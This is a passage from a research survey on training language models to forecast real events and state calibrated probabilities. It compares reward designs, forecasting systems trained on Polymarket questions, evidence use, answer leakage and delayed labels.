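|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
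| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, the doubled Brier term reduced accuracy proportionally more on the harder questions, as the theory predicts. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But on the hardest questions in BigMath, a math dataset, accuracy barely changed (32.3% with correctness only and 31.9% with the doubled term), although giving up would have increased the reward there too. The theory explains the incentive to give up but doesn't predict whether a model will learn to do so during training.

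Rewards that pass the test can still penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One of them gives q, the stated confidence, for a correct answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance of success is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. As intended, models trained on this reward were less overconfident than those trained on correctness alone. However, accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions fell to 33%, so a reward with the right optimum doesn't guarantee good training.

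### Forecasts scored by events

To train on forecasts without waiting for the future, researchers use events that happened after the model's training data ends and show it only earlier news. Four systems illustrate the approach:

- Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, and later added 100,000 questions that a language model generated from sources such as news articles. The prompt contained headlines, and the reward was the negative Brier score.
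- Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions about real events, with a logarithmic reward.
- *AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model searched a news archive itself and forecast each event on several dates, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks. The reward was a negative Brier score summed over all the possible outcomes.
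- Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions. This model also did its own research, and the reward was 1 minus the Brier score.

The table compares their results on held-out questions with those of a larger or better-known model. The "equal odds" column gives the Brier score of a forecaster who assigns every outcome the same probability.

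| System and test | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | ECE after | Comparison model's Brier | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025), Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.202 (o1) | 0.25 |
| *Future-as-Label*, generated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) | 0.25 |
| *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) | 0.25 |
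| *AlphaBet*, Forecast-Dojo | 0.731 | 0.626 | – | – | 0.624 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.771 |
| *AlphaBet*, FutureX | 0.612 | 0.528 | – | – | 0.497 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.680 |
| Afifi and colleagues, Polymarket | – | 0.254 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.25 |

*AlphaBet*'s scores are on a different scale because summing over outcomes doubles the Brier score of a yes-or-no question. The 0.190 in the first row comes from combining seven forecasts per question.

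These results show that a few thousand real outcomes can train a useful forecaster, but some of the gains are less impressive than they look. Before training, Qwen3-32B did little better than always forecasting 50%, so it could have improved just by learning how often such questions resolve to "yes". If 30% of them did, always forecasting 30% would score 0.21, and if 20% did, always forecasting 20% would score 0.16. *Future-as-Label* doesn't compare the trained model with a constant forecast.

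Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat every frontier model they tested, but its Brier score of 0.254 is slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was only 0.002 on 265 questions, and even a gap of 0.010 on 1,265 questions was not statistically significant in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 test. Afifi and colleagues selected questions with market prices between 10% and 90%, which made them harder than average. The market scored 0.189, so much better forecasts were possible. The model improved more clearly in calibration and in how often it gave a forecast, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

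The market was also well ahead in the other two Polymarket comparisons. It scored 0.151 on Turtel and colleagues' questions. On Forecast-Dojo, *AlphaBet*'s logarithmic scores imply that the trained model typically gave the actual outcome about 67% as much probability as the market did, up from 48% before training. A model's forecasts can still contain information that the price doesn't reflect. Turtel and colleagues simulated betting one share on every question, on whichever side the model considered more likely than the market did. This made a profit of $52, compared with $39 using o1's forecasts.

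### Questions without a list of answers

A model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question still has an even chance of being rewarded. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, which a model can rarely answer by luck. OpenForecaster, the resulting model, is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 52,000 questions that language models wrote from news articles. It matched much larger proprietary models, and its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

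Their Brier-based score is the same as the RLCR reward, but they found that it discouraged exploration on hard questions unless they added a further reward for accuracy. By the formula for V, raising the chance of a correct answer from 2% to 4% adds only 0.04² − 0.02² = 0.0012 to the expected reward under RLCR alone. An extra point for a correct answer increases that gain to 0.0212. A reward can therefore favor accuracy in principle but give the model very little reason to look for correct answers it rarely finds.

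### Finding evidence and judging it

A synthetic problem hands the model its evidence, usually in a form that leaves no doubt about what it means. A forecaster of real events has to find the evidence and decide how far to trust it. *AlphaBet* separates two ways to fall short of the best possible forecast. Let P be the posterior given every article available on the forecast date, P_H the posterior given only what the model found, and q the stated probability. For a yes-or-no question and squared error, the expected regret is

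E[(P − P_H)²] + E[(P_H − q)²]

The first term is the information gap and the second is the reporting gap. Suppose a model finds articles about a merger. In half of the situations where it would find these articles, the full evidence supports an 80% chance that the merger goes through, and in the other half it supports 40%. The best forecast from the articles alone is 60%, which leaves an information gap of 0.04. If the model outputs 90%, it adds a reporting gap of 0.09. The total, 0.13, equals the average of (0.8 − 0.9)² and (0.4 − 0.9)².

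Nobody can compute these posteriors for real events, so the researchers estimated the effect of training on each gap by exchanging evidence between models. They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training, then had several models forecast from them without any further searching. The table gives the resulting Brier scores on *AlphaBet*'s scale:

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
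|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

The articles found after training helped every model, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. They were better evidence in general, since they also helped two models that had no part in the training. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so roughly four fifths of the gain in this test came from better use of the evidence. More than half of that 0.06 advantage remained when neither model had articles. The remaining advantage may come from better general expectations about how events turn out, or from less overconfidence.

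This division gives synthetic training a plausible role, since computed posteriors also teach models to turn evidence into probabilities. But the reporting gap in *AlphaBet* covers more than the arithmetic of updating, because the model also has to judge whether a rumor is reliable, whether two articles repeat the same source and how often announced plans fall through. A puzzle that states its likelihoods gives no practice in these judgments. A puzzle designer could invent unreliable sources, but the model would learn the designer's assumptions about their reliability.

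Training on prepared evidence may even make a model search less. When *AlphaBet* applied OpenForecaster's method to GLM-4.5-Air, the number of searches and other tool calls per forecast fell from 12.4 to 8.3. The model's Brier score on Forecast-Dojo worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, almost as bad as equal odds, although its score on FutureX improved. Searching less isn't necessarily worse, however. Afifi and colleagues' model went from 3.8 search attempts per question to 2.25, partly because it stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing, and its calibration improved.

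Work by Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, also shows the value of good evidence. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* explains that the most successful entrants in forecasting tournaments had combined an off-the-shelf model with a system for gathering context. Afifi and colleagues report that Mantic's training raised the score of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 7 points when the prompt included research and by 3 points when it didn't.

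*AlphaBet* also gets more training data from each event by asking the model to forecast it on several dates. These forecasts share one outcome, so they don't provide independent labels, but the model sees different evidence each time. Using several dates per event instead of one lowered the Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.668 to 0.626. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Adding a notebook that carried the model's conclusions from one date to the next brought no further improvement.

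### Extreme and uninformative forecasts

Outcome rewards can push forecasts towards 0% and 100%, especially when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiments, standard GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. One model generated reasoning that Donald Trump was very unlikely to say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event, followed by a probability of exactly 0. Without the division, some responses mixed Chinese with English or broke off mid-sentence. The researchers added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, which reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them.

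To keep the model from memorizing outcomes, Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, in chronological order.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by retreating to a safe number such as the base rate. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a more general weakness, that a model can earn such rewards without sound reasoning. They suggest also rewarding consistent reasoning and correct answers to related subquestions.

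A transcript published by Afifi and colleagues shows how this can happen. Their trained model had to forecast, as of June 11, 2026, whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It relied on material from the 2024 election campaign, and its reasoning covered what Trump would do if elected. It gave a probability of 20%, and the question resolved to "no". In training, that forecast would have earned 0.96 out of 1, even though its evidence was two years out of date. Scoring against a computed posterior would not have rewarded this lucky mistake, but nobody could have computed one for this question.

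### Leaked answers

Questions about past events can reveal their own answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model tested on it in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the question has already been settled. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another allowed similar deductions. In a third dataset, generated from news reports, even weak classifiers could predict more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers from shortcuts in the questions. News reports are more likely to cover things that happened than things that didn't, so a question about an oddly specific event suggests that the event occurred.

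*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, in which the inputs contain later information, from parametric leakage, in which the model has already learned the outcome in pretraining. Search engines are a common source of feature leakage. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and restricted the results to before October 2024, one page dated January 2024 mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won that October. Even correctly dated pages can leak information through their ranking. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 favored articles about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021.

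Parametric leakage is hard to rule out because published cutoff dates are unreliable. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information about events after October 2023, but when a prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The safest rule is to use only events that happened after the model's release, as *AlphaBet* does.

Leaks do more damage in training than in testing because the reward trains the model to look for them. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of their selected questions gave away information about the answer, even though they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. Training on the questions without removing the leaks made the model worse at forecasting. Only 7% of the roughly 745,000 generated questions passed all their filters. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the same work,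 also reports that training on the uncurated questions lowers performance.

One training question can also leak information about the answer to another. A model that learns who won an election has an unfair advantage on a later training question about who won the primaries. Putting the questions in chronological order helps, but Paleka and colleagues note that it doesn't reproduce the task of forecasting far ahead.

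Filters can also discard valid evidence. Afifi and colleagues check each search result with a list of blocked sites, a date filter and a language model. Four of the five language models they considered discarded valid evidence too often. In the Iran example, the filters rejected both pages that the forecasting model tried to open, which may be one reason it relied on old material. Chandak and colleagues use a fixed archive of dated articles, as does *AlphaBet*. This avoids most of the filtering but omits much of the web.

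Market prices can also leak other forecasters' predictions to a model. Every model that Afifi and colleagues tested moved towards the market price when it had access to it, and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price raised the frontier models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any effect of training. A model that can see the price may therefore seem to forecast well when it is mostly copying.

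### Labels that arrive late

A program can produce a million synthetic problems in the time it takes one election to resolve. Researchers avoid the wait by using past events, but they can only use events the model hasn't learned about. As Lee and colleagues point out, this leaves little usable data for the newest models, which are the best starting point for training. The available questions then come from a short period, such as the seven months covered by *AlphaBet*'s training forecasts. A model trained on economic indicators during a boom may do badly in a recession.

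Lee and colleagues propose several ways to get more labels. Trainers could use older events that the model remembers poorly, or invent alternative histories in which events turned out differently. They could also use a later forecast as the label for an earlier one. Suppose a rocket has a 60% chance of passing a test in February, and its launch in March has a 90% chance of success if it passes and 20% if it doesn't. The right forecast in December is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The outcome in March has a variance of 0.236 around this figure, while an accurate forecast made after the test has a variance of 0.118. The later forecast therefore provides a label with half the variance, a month sooner. If the February forecast is biased, though, the model will learn the bias.

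### No direct test of transfer

No published study appears to have trained a language model on computed posteriors and then tested it on real forecasting questions, or to have trained one on a mix of both. It is therefore unknown whether training on synthetic posteriors improves forecasts of real events.

Some studies come close. Zhang and colleagues tested posterior-trained models on outside benchmarks, but none of these included questions about future events. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trains models to match target distributions over sets of valid outputs. This teaches them to generate random answers in the right proportions, which is different from judging how likely an event is. The "synthetic" questions in *Future-as-Label* and Turtel and colleagues' earlier work are not examples either, because only their wording is generated, while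 the events and the outcomes used as labels are real.

OpenForecaster provides evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from forecasting to general benchmarks. But lower confidence alone could explain the transfer, so the result doesn't show that practice on puzzles would help with forecasting.

*AlphaBet*'s saved articles would allow a fairly clean test. Researchers could train copies of one model on computed posteriors, on real outcomes, and on posteriors followed by outcomes, then have them all forecast from the same articles. A fourth copy, with temperature scaling but no training, would show how much of any gain came from lower confidence alone. Comparing forecasts made with and without the articles would show whether training on posteriors had improved how the model uses evidence or only the probabilities it starts from.

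The main obstacle is the small number of test questions. Turtel and colleagues' significance tests suggest that detecting a Brier difference of 0.005 between two models would take roughly 4,000 to 6,000 questions, and Forecast-Dojo's test set has only 230 events. Copies of the same model would make more similar errors, so comparing them would take fewer questions, but a small benefit from synthetic training could still go undetected.
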